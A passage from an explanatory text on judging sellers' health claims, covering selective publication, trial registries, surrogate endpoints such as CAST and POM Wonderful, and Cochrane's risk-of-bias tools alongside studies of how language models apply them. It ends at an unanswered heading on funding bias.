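The Madison study was made public, but companies can also withhold whole trials. The best-known measurement of this practice comes from antidepressant trials. American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plans and results of the trials behind a new drug, whether or not a journal publishes them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

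The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that presented them as positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have seen 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, presented as positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published articles overstated the drugs' average effect by about a third.

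But all 12 drugs still did better than placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled every trial of each one. An assistant would have been about right to cut the published effect by a quarter, but wrong about all 12 drugs if it had dismissed the literature as company propaganda.

Turner and co-authors updated the work in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15, much better than the 3 of 36 in the earlier study. They still overstated the drugs' effect, but by roughly half as much as before. Selective publication has become less common, at least in a closely regulated industry, but an assistant still needs to account for it.

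### Comparing the report with the plan

Turner and colleagues could find the missing and altered trials only because the companies had filed their plans first. Public registration lets anyone make the same check. Before recruiting anyone, researchers post an entry in a database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry states the primary outcome, when they will measure it, whom they will study and how many participants they want. The database dates each entry and keeps earlier versions.

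An assistant can look up the trial's registry entry, check that it predates the results, and compare it with the advertisement. Suppose a sleep company registered "change in total sleep at eight weeks" for all its participants but now advertises deep sleep at four weeks among women over fifty. The company has changed the outcome, when it was measured, and which participants it covers. The assistant can then check whether the company's other registered trials have results. This can replace the guess behind a Bayes factor of 4.4 with a count of successes and failures.

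Matching outcomes takes some medical knowledge, because researchers often use different words for the same thing. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested four small, freely available language models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on pairs of planned and reported outcomes from published trials. A human annotator had labelled each pair as matching or different. For example, "log HbA1c", a blood-sugar measure, matches "glycaemic control", but "blood pressure" doesn't match "systolic BP", which covers only part of it. They asked each model whether each pair matched, then combined the best three models' answers by vote.

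On 2,496 test pairs, the vote reached an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of true matches that a system finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The vote's accuracy was 90%, but a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 79%, because that was the share of pairs that were different. The vote missed about a fifth of the true matches, so an assistant that relied on it would wrongly suspect that about one in five correctly reported outcomes had been switched.

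Stricter instructions could make this worse. With a single change to the prompt, Ajdovec and colleagues told the four models to reject partly reported outcomes. This made Llama over-discount, and the share of true matches it accepted fell from 58% to 33%.

Older language models that other researchers had trained for this task scored between 0.87 and 0.90, though on a version of the data that still contained duplicates, which probably made the task easier. Ajdovec and colleagues did their work in the 2024/25 academic year with models that were small even then, so their results are weak evidence of what a leading model can do now. Even with a better model, the method would compare only outcomes. Quincy could have reported the same nine tasks it had planned but changed which people it counted, and a check for switched outcomes would have missed the change.

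### When there is no registered plan

Many sellers, especially outside medicine, never register their studies. Almost nobody registers a trial of scheduling software, so a missing registration there is no sign of bad faith. The seller may still have a private plan for the study. An ethics board normally reviews a health study's protocol before the study begins, and an assistant in contact with the seller can ask for the dated protocol.

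Failing that, the report usually contains clues. The advertised result should include everyone who entered the trial, but Prevagen's was based on 100 of 218 participants. The assistant can also multiply the number of outcomes by the number of subgroups and measurement dates to estimate how many chances the seller had to find a favorable result. It can then look for the result in all participants. If the report gives only an improvement "in adults with mild symptoms", the overall result was probably disappointing.

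When the assistant doesn't know how many chances the seller had to get a positive result, it can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks a seller with one positive trial is equally likely to have run only that trial or to have run five. The seller would then get a positive result 90% of the time if the product works and about 14% of the time if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is about 6.5, which raises a starting probability of 0.2 to 0.62. A single registered trial would have raised it to 0.80, but 0.62 is still high enough to justify buying the $25 capsules.

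## Surrogate endpoints: heart rhythm drugs and pomegranate juice

A company can run a sound randomised trial, report every result it planned to report, and still mislead buyers because it measured the wrong thing. Many sellers have data only on a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood value. Their argument then depends on two claims, that the product changes the measurement and that changing the measurement brings the benefit. In the 1980s doctors had good evidence for the first claim about certain heart drugs, but many patients died because the second was false. The maker of POM Wonderful pomegranate juice had weak evidence for both claims about its product.

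### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. A lower chamber may then contract before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, and heart attack survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths, though nobody knew whether they did.

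The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this on people who'd had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before random assignment, doctors tried the patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked their heart recordings. By March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 75% of the 2,309 recruits, a result a manufacturer could truthfully have advertised. Only patients whose extra beats had been suppressed entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So everyone the researchers then followed had already improved on the surrogate endpoint.

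The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on those drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
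| Risk of death | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4. The difference of 4.8 percentage points means one extra death for every 21 patients treated. It is four times its standard error, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor treating a few of these patients would have had little warning. The heart rhythm recordings looked better, and when a patient died, the original heart attack would have seemed a sufficient explanation.

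CAST's results are also easy to over-apply. Its researchers said they didn't know whether the results held for other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied them to many heart conditions the trial hadn't covered. An assistant that has learned only that flecainide kills would make the same mistake.

### What POM Wonderful's advertisements inferred

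POM Wonderful and its owners spent over $35 million on pomegranate research, sponsoring more than a hundred studies. From 2003 to 2010, the company used some of them to advertise its juice and pills as protection against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC ruled against the company in 2013, and a federal appeals court upheld most of that decision in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015). Judge Srinivasan's opinion describes the studies in detail.

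The main surrogate for heart disease was the thickness of the artery walls in the neck, which indicates how much plaque has built up. POM sponsored three studies of it, each named here for its lead researcher.

| Study | People | Comparison | Change in artery thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviram | 19 | Ten drank juice for a year and nine didn't, without random assignment | Down by up to 30% with juice, up 9% without |
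| Ornish | 73 | Randomised, with a placebo drink, for a year | No significant difference |
| Davidson | 289 | Randomised, with a placebo drink, for 18 months | No significant difference |

Ornish's study finished in 2005 and Davidson's in 2006. POM still announced a "30% DECREASE IN ARTERIAL PLAQUE" in its 2007 newsletter, and in 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on seventy advertisements featuring Aviram's study. It also delayed publication of Davidson's results until 2009, so anyone who searched the journals before then would have missed the largest trial.

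Another advertisement relied on two surrogates, an enzyme called ACE and plaque. It stated that the juice inhibited ACE by 36% in two weeks, and that inhibiting ACE slows the build-up of plaque. The 36% figure came from ten patients with no control group. Even if it was right, a reader would have to infer an effect on plaque from the effect on ACE, and then an effect on heart disease from the effect on plaque.

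The prostate claims relied on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. If PSA is still detectable after surgery to remove the prostate, some cancer is usually present, and the time PSA takes to double indicates how fast the cancer is growing. Allan Pantuck of UCLA gave juice to 46 men who had had surgery or other treatment for prostate cancer. Their average doubling time rose from 15 months to 54, and POM advertised the increase. But the study had no control group, and Pantuck noted that doubling times commonly lengthen after surgery or radiation anyway. The FTC also cited testimony from experts on both sides that doubling time wasn't an accepted surrogate. Since all 46 men already had cancer, the study also couldn't show that juice prevents it.

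Later placebo-controlled trials weakened the case further. *The influence of lifestyle changes (diet, exercise and stress reduction)* summarises one in which pomegranate extract did not significantly lengthen PSA doubling times among 183 men with rising PSA. *Plant Bioactives and the Prevention of Prostate Cancer* lists a Swiss trial in which 109 men with advanced cancer drank juice or a placebo for four weeks, and PSA levels did not differ significantly between the two groups. There is little reason to think that pomegranate slows the rise of PSA, regardless of whether a slower rise would help patients.

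### How the company argued

POM defended its choice of measurements. Ornish had run a separate trial with 45 heart patients, in which the juice group did better on one of three measures of blood flow to the heart. Ornish testified that blood flow is the "bottom line" in heart disease, and POM pointed out that doctors routinely consider markers beyond the two the FDA recognised. The FTC treated this point as an admission that the study used no accepted surrogate.

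An assistant needn't be so strict. A measurement can be informative without official recognition, and a clear improvement in blood flow would be some evidence of benefit. Ornish's trial is weak for other reasons. The placebo group had worse blood flow from the start, and the trial ended after three of its planned twelve months because POM's owners hadn't provided the money for the rest.

POM also argued that it is unreasonable to require randomised trials for a food. It said that nobody can "blind" a fruit, and that doctors can't ethically deprive a control group of a nutrient for a decade. Srinivasan replied that POM's own researchers had made placebo drinks, that its pills were easy to imitate, and that going without pomegranate juice harms nobody. If trials cost too much, the company could still advertise weaker evidence as long as it disclosed the limits.

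The court sided with POM on one point, reducing the number of randomised trials the FTC had required before any future claim about disease from at least two to one. The FTC's requirement was another example of over-discounting. Srinivasan wrote that a blanket demand for two trials could deny people useful and truthful information about a product that a single excellent trial had shown to work.

### Four ways a surrogate fails

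In 1996, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed why surrogate endpoints can fail, and the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces their diagrams. One reason is that the measurement may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Grey hair is more common among people who die of heart disease because both become more likely with age, but dyeing it doesn't reduce the risk of death. Extra heartbeats may have been partly like this, if a badly damaged heart tends to produce them and also, separately, tends to stop.

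Even when a measurement tracks one cause of an outcome, the outcome may have other causes. Plaque and the blood's tendency to clot both contribute to heart attacks, so a product that thinned plaque without affecting clotting would prevent fewer heart attacks than someone looking only at plaque would expect.

A product can also cause harm through an effect that the measurement doesn't capture. This almost certainly happened in CAST, though its researchers couldn't identify the mechanism. Suppose suppressing the extra beats lowered the risk of death from 3.5% to 2.5%, but another effect of the drugs added 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 8.3%. The total would be the same if suppression did nothing and the other effect added 4.8 points. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations, and the difference hardly matters to a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

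Finally, a useful product may work in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gives the example of smoking habits, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing programmes that teach people not to smoke. They would be useless for testing a drug meant to prevent the cancer directly, because the drug could halve the number of cases without changing how much people smoked.

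### Prentice's criteria

Prentice also proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for a true outcome if a valid test of whether treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the measurement and T for the true outcome. In simplified notation (Prentice used rates that change over time), there are two working criteria:

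1. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among people with the same measurements, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they got.
2. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The measurement carries some information about the outcome.

The second condition is easy to satisfy, and extra heartbeats satisfied it. The first requires the measurement to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. If that had been true in CAST, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, patients on the drugs would have died less often than patients on placebo. They died more often, so the first condition didn't hold.

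Prentice had to add a condition that rules out treatments whose good and bad effects on the measurement cancel out exactly in the outcome. The definition also ties a surrogate to particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing two cholesterol drugs.

Few measurements could meet such a strict standard, and it's hard to prove that one does, because an analyst would have to show that no other route exists. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) credits Prentice with making researchers take the question seriously, but suspects that the definition also made them too pessimistic.

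### Comparing effects across trials

A more practical approach asks whether the surrogate has predicted treatment effects in the past. Researchers collect randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. For each trial they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the outcome, b. They then fit a line through the trials:

b = α + β × a

If the trials lie close to the line, a new product's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome fairly well. The usual measure of this fit is R², the share of the variation in b between trials that a accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the surrogate has no predictive value.

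Sellers more often offer a correlation between individuals, such as the finding that patients with better readings live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) uses breast cancer trials to show that such a correlation can be poor evidence of a treatment's benefit. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and some of them have no tumour left in the samples the surgeon removes. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But when the researchers compared whole trials, treatments that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more relapses (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

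Both can be true for three reasons. First, patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever the treatment. This confounding makes the two correlate even if changing one does nothing to the other. Second, the treatment may affect the outcome directly, as in CAST. Third, doctors act on the surrogate, which Buyse and colleagues consider the most important reason. If doctors give stronger follow-up treatment to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may catch up, which would erase the advantage of the better first drug.

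The method gave a much better result for a different breast cancer measure, survival without relapse. In trials of treatment after surgery for one type of early breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the effect on this measure predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

Such a result can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease got worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest this is probably because patients now have more treatments available after the disease gets worse. So a seller's paper validating a surrogate may be correct but not apply to this year's product.

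### Blood pressure, HIV and the cost of waiting

An assistant that dismissed every surrogate endpoint would reject much of modern medicine. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is the standard example. Many trials, with drugs that work in different ways, have found that lowering systolic pressure reduces strokes. A side effect peculiar to one drug can't explain a benefit that appears with all of them.

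The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the measurements the agency has accepted or would consider. It includes blood pressure for drugs of any mechanism and an undetectable level of HIV in the blood for antiviral drugs. Both can support traditional approval, which requires a surrogate known to predict a real benefit. Others, such as reduced amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease, support only accelerated approval, which requires a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict one. If later trials fail to confirm the benefit, the FDA removes the surrogate from the table.

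Sellers could easily misuse this table. Each entry covers a particular disease, group of patients and type of drug, and the FDA warns that a surrogate suitable for one programme may be wrong for another. Bone density, for example, is acceptable evidence for an osteoporosis drug in men, but only once the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. An assistant that reads "uses an FDA-recognised endpoint" on a supplement's page should look up what the entry covers.

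The main argument for surrogate endpoints is that they make trials shorter. In the early breast cancer trials, it took about 6 years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die and about 13 for a fifth to die, so a trial that waited for deaths would have taken roughly twice as long. During the extra years, patients go without a drug that works, and researchers wait longer to learn how to improve it. This argument is strong for a slow, deadly disease but much weaker for sleep capsules, because a company can ask people within weeks whether they feel more rested.

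An assistant can put rough numbers on both steps of the seller's argument. Suppose a good trial makes it 80% likely that a product changes the measurement. If that change is 90% likely to bring the benefit, as it might be for blood pressure, the product has a 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 probability of working. If the change is only 50% likely to bring the benefit, the probability falls to 0.40. The buyer of sleep capsules, who needed a probability above 0.42, should buy in the first case but not the second. The assistant has to consider separately any harm the product might do in other ways. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, also gives surrogate results a lower rating because they are indirect evidence.

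### Minutes in an app as proof of learning

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Suppose a company selling a maths app to schools advertises that pupils with the app practise 40 minutes more each week, and that pupils who practise more get better exam marks. Suppose too that the 40-minute figure comes from a proper randomised trial. The school wants its pupils to know more maths, and practice time is a surrogate for that.

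The link between minutes and marks is only a correlation across pupils. Keen pupils practise more and do better in exams, with or without an app. An app could increase minutes through badges and cartoon rewards that teach nothing. It could also replace time with a good teacher, and the minutes wouldn't show that harm. Once teachers start checking the minutes, some pupils will leave the app running while they do something else.

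Trials of earlier apps would help. The five below are invented, and each compares classes with and without an app.

| App | Extra minutes a week | Extra points on a quiz a month later | Extra points in the final exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 4 | 2 |

A line predicting exam gains from added minutes has an R² of about 0.02. It predicts a gain of 1.8 exam points for an app that adds 10 minutes and 1.4 for one that adds 50, so the school can learn almost nothing from the advertised 40 minutes about how this app compares with its rivals. For the delayed quiz, R² is about 0.98, and the line predicts that a new app that raised quiz scores by 3 points would raise exam marks by about 1.5. Five trials are too few for much confidence in either line, but they would be enough reason for an assistant to ask the company for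 quiz scores.

An app that explains fractions well can look worse than a tedious one when judged by minutes of use, because pupils may get through the exercises in half the time. Very low use is more informative, since an app that pupils never open can't teach them anything.

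## Language models applying medicine's appraisal tools

Medicine's risk-of-bias forms are convenient for testing language models because reviewers have already filled them in for thousands of published trials. The best-known form for randomised trials is Cochrane's RoB 2. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the trials on a question.

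### How RoB 2 works

*Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) divides the possible sources of bias into five domains. An assessor applies the tool to one result rather than a whole trial, since the same trial may count deaths reliably but measure pain badly.

| Domain | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | Did chance decide who got what? Could recruiters foresee the next assignment? Do the groups differ at the start by more than chance would explain? |
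| 2. Departures from the intended treatment | Did participants or staff know who got what? Did being in a trial change the treatment people received? Did the analysis keep people in their assigned groups? |
| 3. Missing outcome data | Does nearly everyone have a result? If not, did people's results affect whether they went missing? |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Was the method suitable, and the same in both groups? Could knowing the treatment have influenced the measurement? |
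| 5. Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers follow a plan made before they saw the results? Did they pick this result from several measurements or analyses? |

Each domain has a short list of mostly factual signalling questions. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Probably yes" has the same effect as "yes". Some questions apply only if an earlier one got a particular answer; if it didn't, the assessor marks them "not applicable". Rules then turn the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

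In the first domain, for example, the rating depends largely on whether the trial concealed the next assignment from the people enrolling participants. A nurse who knows that the next patient will get the real drug might save the place for someone healthier. If the trial didn't conceal assignments, the domain is rated "high risk" regardless of the other answers. If the report doesn't mention concealment, the rating is "some concerns", or "high risk" if the groups also look suspiciously different at the start.

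A report that only calls a trial "randomised" counts as giving no information on how the researchers randomised it. But if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator and the article leaves out a detail, it may be reasonable for assessors to answer "probably yes".

The overall judgement is normally the worst of the five domain judgements. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) add in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* that ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can amount to high risk if together they substantially lower confidence in the result. Assessors may override the rules if they explain why.

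### A sleep trial with missing diaries

Suppose the sleep capsule company links to a short trial report. A computer at an outside firm assigned 120 poor sleepers, after they had enrolled, to the capsule or an identical dummy, 60 to each. The groups slept about equally at the start, and neither participants nor staff knew who had which. After eight weeks, 58 people in the dummy group and 45 in the capsule group handed in their final sleep diary. Most of those who left the capsule group said they were sleeping worse. Among the people who handed in diaries, the capsule group slept 25 minutes longer. The company had registered this outcome and analysis before recruiting anyone.

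| Domain | Main facts | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random, concealed, similar groups at the start | Low risk |
| 2 | Nobody knew the assignments, and the analysis kept people in their assigned groups | Low risk |
| 3 | 17 of 120 diaries missing, 15 of them from one group, where people left because of how they slept | High risk |
| 4 | Same diary for both groups, filled in by people who didn't know their treatment | Low risk |
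| 5 | The result matches the registered plan | Low risk |

The result is therefore at high risk of bias overall. The analysis left out the people without diaries, but this doesn't count against the result in RoB 2's second domain because the third domain already covers it.

A buyer can't tell from the label how much the missing diaries matter. If the 15 people who left the capsule group slept as long as the dummy group on average, the benefit across all 60 would be about 19 minutes. If they slept 75 minutes less, there would be no benefit, but the label would still be "high risk". RoB 2 has space for the likely direction of the bias, which here favours the capsule, but not for its size.

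Researchers can estimate the typical size of the bias from a given flaw by comparing many trials with and without it. In the largest such study that Higgins and colleagues cite, trials with subjective outcomes exaggerated the odds ratio by 23% on average if they lacked double blinding or didn't report it clearly. Other research found little sign of this bias for deaths and other objective outcomes. So an assistant should discount the results of an unblinded trial that measured how rested people feel, but lack of blinding is little reason to discount a trial that counted deaths.

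### ROBINS-I and GRADE

The company's survey of buyers and non-buyers isn't a trial, so RoB 2 doesn't apply to it. A related tool, ROBINS-I, covers non-randomised studies of interventions. The assessor first describes the randomised trial that the study is trying to imitate, then looks for ways the study falls short of that trial. Three of the tool's seven domains concern confounding, how people came to be in the study, and whether the researchers correctly recorded who had the intervention. The other four resemble the last four in RoB 2. In the original 2016 version, the main judgements of risk of bias are low, moderate, serious and critical. A low rating means the study is about as trustworthy as a well-run randomised trial, and few studies get one because confounding is so hard to rule out.

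Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of all the evidence on an outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and signs of unpublished studies. They can raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses bring larger effects, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. Guyatt notes in *How to rate Risk of bias in Randomized controlled trials* that randomised trials and observational studies can both mislead if their design or conduct is flawed.

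The flaws in the earlier cases belong in different places on these forms.

| Flaw | Case | Where an assessor would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose to join | Illinois wellness programme | ROBINS-I, confounding |
| Favourable subgroup picked afterwards | Prevagen | RoB 2, domain 5 |
| Unpublished trials | Antidepressants | GRADE, publication bias |
| Surrogate endpoint | Pomegranate juice and artery walls | GRADE, indirectness |

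A model trained only to apply RoB 2 could correctly rate a trial as having a low risk of bias even if the seller has four unpublished failed trials or has measured an outcome that doesn't matter to the buyer.

### LogiMed-RoB and the 45% figure

Filling in RoB 2 requires understanding the trial and following the tool's rules. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark meant to test these two abilities separately. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its 14,820 questions about 860 trials. Developers have since released newer models.

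Most of the questions come from 626 RoB 2 assessments. For each, a model answered 22 signalling questions and judged the five domains and the overall risk. Huang and colleagues then checked whether these outputs fitted together. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the whole:

- It handled 98.88% of conditional questions consistently, which means answering "not applicable" exactly when its earlier answers made a question irrelevant.
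- Its domain judgements matched what the rules gave from its own answers 87.61% of the time.
- Its overall judgement was the worst of its own domain judgements 99.64% of the time.
- It completed 45.13% of assessments with no inconsistency at any step.

These scores measure consistency, not correctness. A model that misread every trial but followed the rules would score 100%.

An inconsistent model might answer that whether a sleep diary was missing probably depended on how the person slept, and then judge the missing-data domain to be at low risk of bias. This would be an example of the recognition–use gap within a single form.

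Most of the fall to 45% comes from the second domain, on departures from the intended treatment, although Huang and colleagues attribute it to errors that compound from step to step. Gemini's consistency in the five domains was 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99%. Multiplying these gives 47%, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five domains were consistent. Without the second domain, the product would be 81%.

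The benchmark's rules for that domain may be wrong. In a worked example, Gemini answered that participants and staff knew the assignments, that the trial caused no departures from the intended treatment, and that the analysis was appropriate, and it judged the domain to be at low risk. Huang and colleagues mark this as an error and give "some concerns" as the correct judgement, but Cochrane's table gives low risk for this combination of answers. The example may be an isolated mistake. In the second domain, the benchmark's rules, applied to Gemini's answers, matched the human experts 68% of the time, while Gemini's direct judgements matched only 56%, which would be surprising if the rules were badly wrong. But trials in which everyone knows the treatment are common, so one wrong rule could lower many scores, and the 45% figure needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

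Across all domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct judgements matched the experts' 68% of the time. When Huang and colleagues instead applied the rules to its answers to the factual questions, agreement rose to 71%. It rose much more for two weaker models, from 46% to 67% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35% to 58% for Qwen3 32B, but stayed at 55% for GPT 5.1. So a developer can often improve an appraisal with little effort by asking the model only the factual questions and having an ordinary program apply the rules.

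### Right answers with the wrong sentences

The rest of LogiMed-RoB tests whether models give correct judgements for the right reasons. It uses 1,048 items from RoB 1, Cochrane's earlier tool, for which reviewers had quoted the sentences that supported their judgements. Each model read an excerpt, picked the supporting sentences and judged the risk. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between the two selections:

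overlap = sentences that both chose / sentences that either chose

If the reviewers chose one sentence and the model chose that sentence and one other, the overlap is 0.5. Huang and colleagues call a correct judgement with an overlap below 0.8 a "blind guess". Blind guesses made up 35.5% of all items for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 32% and 48% for the other models.

The term "blind guess" is too harsh. When Huang and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.1, Gemini 3 Flash's rate dropped from about 46% to 3%, so in most of its "blind guesses" it had found some of the reviewers' sentences. A model may not be guessing even when there is no overlap. For an item about missing outcome data in a trial of a skin disease, the reviewers' sentence gave the number of patients the researchers planned to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked sentences on how the researchers had filled in missing data and which participants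 they had analysed, which seem more relevant.

More worryingly, the models misjudged between 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 40% (Baichuan M2) of items even when the overlap was at least 0.8. An assistant may therefore quote the right passage from a seller's study and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Models against human reviewers

Other researchers have compared models' finished assessments with published human ones. Many of them report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

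κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 60% of trials and would agree on 50% by chance alone, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, preregistered a test of four models from early 2025 on 200 trials, half assessed with RoB 1 and half with RoB 2. Agreement with the published judgements (κ) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1, and from 0.06 for ChatGPT o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0 on RoB 2. The models tended to rate trials as more biased than the reviewers had. They were also inconsistent when they assessed the same RoB 2 trials again (κ 0.34 to 0.52).

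*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compares three RoB 2 assessments of each of 50 trials, one by the original reviewers, one by a new panel that hadn't seen the original judgements, and one by ChatGPT-o3. The model rated 34% of the trials as having a high risk of bias, the panel 22% and the original reviewers 12%.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) included the RoB 2 rules in their instructions to o3-mini-high, another early-2025 model, and had it assess 29 trials twice. They counted both "some concerns" and "high risk" as warnings. The model matched Cochrane's reviewers on 73.1% of domain judgements the first time and 75.9% the second. But the reviewers had given low risk in 79% of cases, so a program that always answered "low" would have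 scored higher without catching any flaws. Over both rounds, the model gave 48 false alarms (21% of the sound domains) and missed 26 problems (42% of the flawed domains).

Models can also err on the lenient side. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, had ChatGPT-4o assess 75 trials with RoB 1 from their methods sections alone. It agreed with the human reviewers on 51% of overall judgements, against 37% expected by chance, and was more lenient in 30 of the 37 disagreements. The human reviewers could use whole reports and protocols, and may have found problems there that the methods sections left out.

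Instructions may also account for some of the strictness. Gandhi and colleagues told ChatGPT-o3 to rely strictly on reported information and not to speculate, but RoB 2 expects assessors to answer "probably yes" when the circumstances of a trial make that reasonable. A model that isn't allowed to make that judgment will flag more concerns. An assistant with similar instructions would probably discount trials too heavily, especially sound trials with brief reports.

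### How far human labels can be trusted

Human reviewers also often disagree when they apply RoB 2. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier agreement figures for human reviewers, which appear below with those from the model studies. All the figures are for the overall RoB 2 judgement. Researchers calculated them with different versions of kappa, so small differences mean little.

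| Who agreed with whom | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Four models and published reviewers (Nyrhi and colleagues) | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and the original reviewers (Gandhi and colleagues) | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and the new panel | 0.23 |
| The new panel and the original reviewers | 0.36 |
| Members of the new panel with one another | 0.56 |
| Human reviewers in one earlier study (Vidor and colleagues) | 0.16 |
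| Human reviewers in another, before written instructions | −0.15 |
| The same study's last 11 trials, with written instructions | 0.42 |

Raters disagree on the overall judgement partly because it combines the five domains, so one disputed answer can change it. They also disagree on the individual questions. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two expert raters agreed with a kappa of 0.40 on 440 signalling questions.

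This disagreement limits what a comparison with human labels can prove. Suppose reviewers answer a yes-or-no question about bias correctly 75% of the time. A perfect model would match them on 75% of trials. A model as accurate as the reviewers, but with unrelated errors, would match them on 62.5%, because both would be right in 56.25% of cases and both wrong in 6.25%. Neither score would be enough to determine whether the model or the label was wrong in a particular case. Labels can also contain simple mistakes, such as what Lai and colleagues took to be a typing error in one of the Cochrane assessments they used as the correct answers.

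But human labels aren't arbitrary. In the trial-by-trial results from Gandhi and colleagues, the original reviewers rated six trials as high risk. The new panel independently gave five of them the same rating, and ChatGPT-o3 gave it to three. The panel agreed with five of the model's 17 high-risk ratings. The model was probably flagging many of the wrong trials, not just applying a stricter standard.

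Clearer forms and instructions may help both people and models. Vidor and colleagues tried a simpler tool, ROBUST-RCT, on nine trials. Three medical students agreed moderately with one another (κ 0.49), and three of the four models reached at least moderate agreement with the students' joint answers, though this was measured with a different statistic. Nine trials is a very small sample, and agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Raters using a form that asked only whether a trial had a placebo group would agree very well but miss most flaws.

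### Should funding count as a bias?

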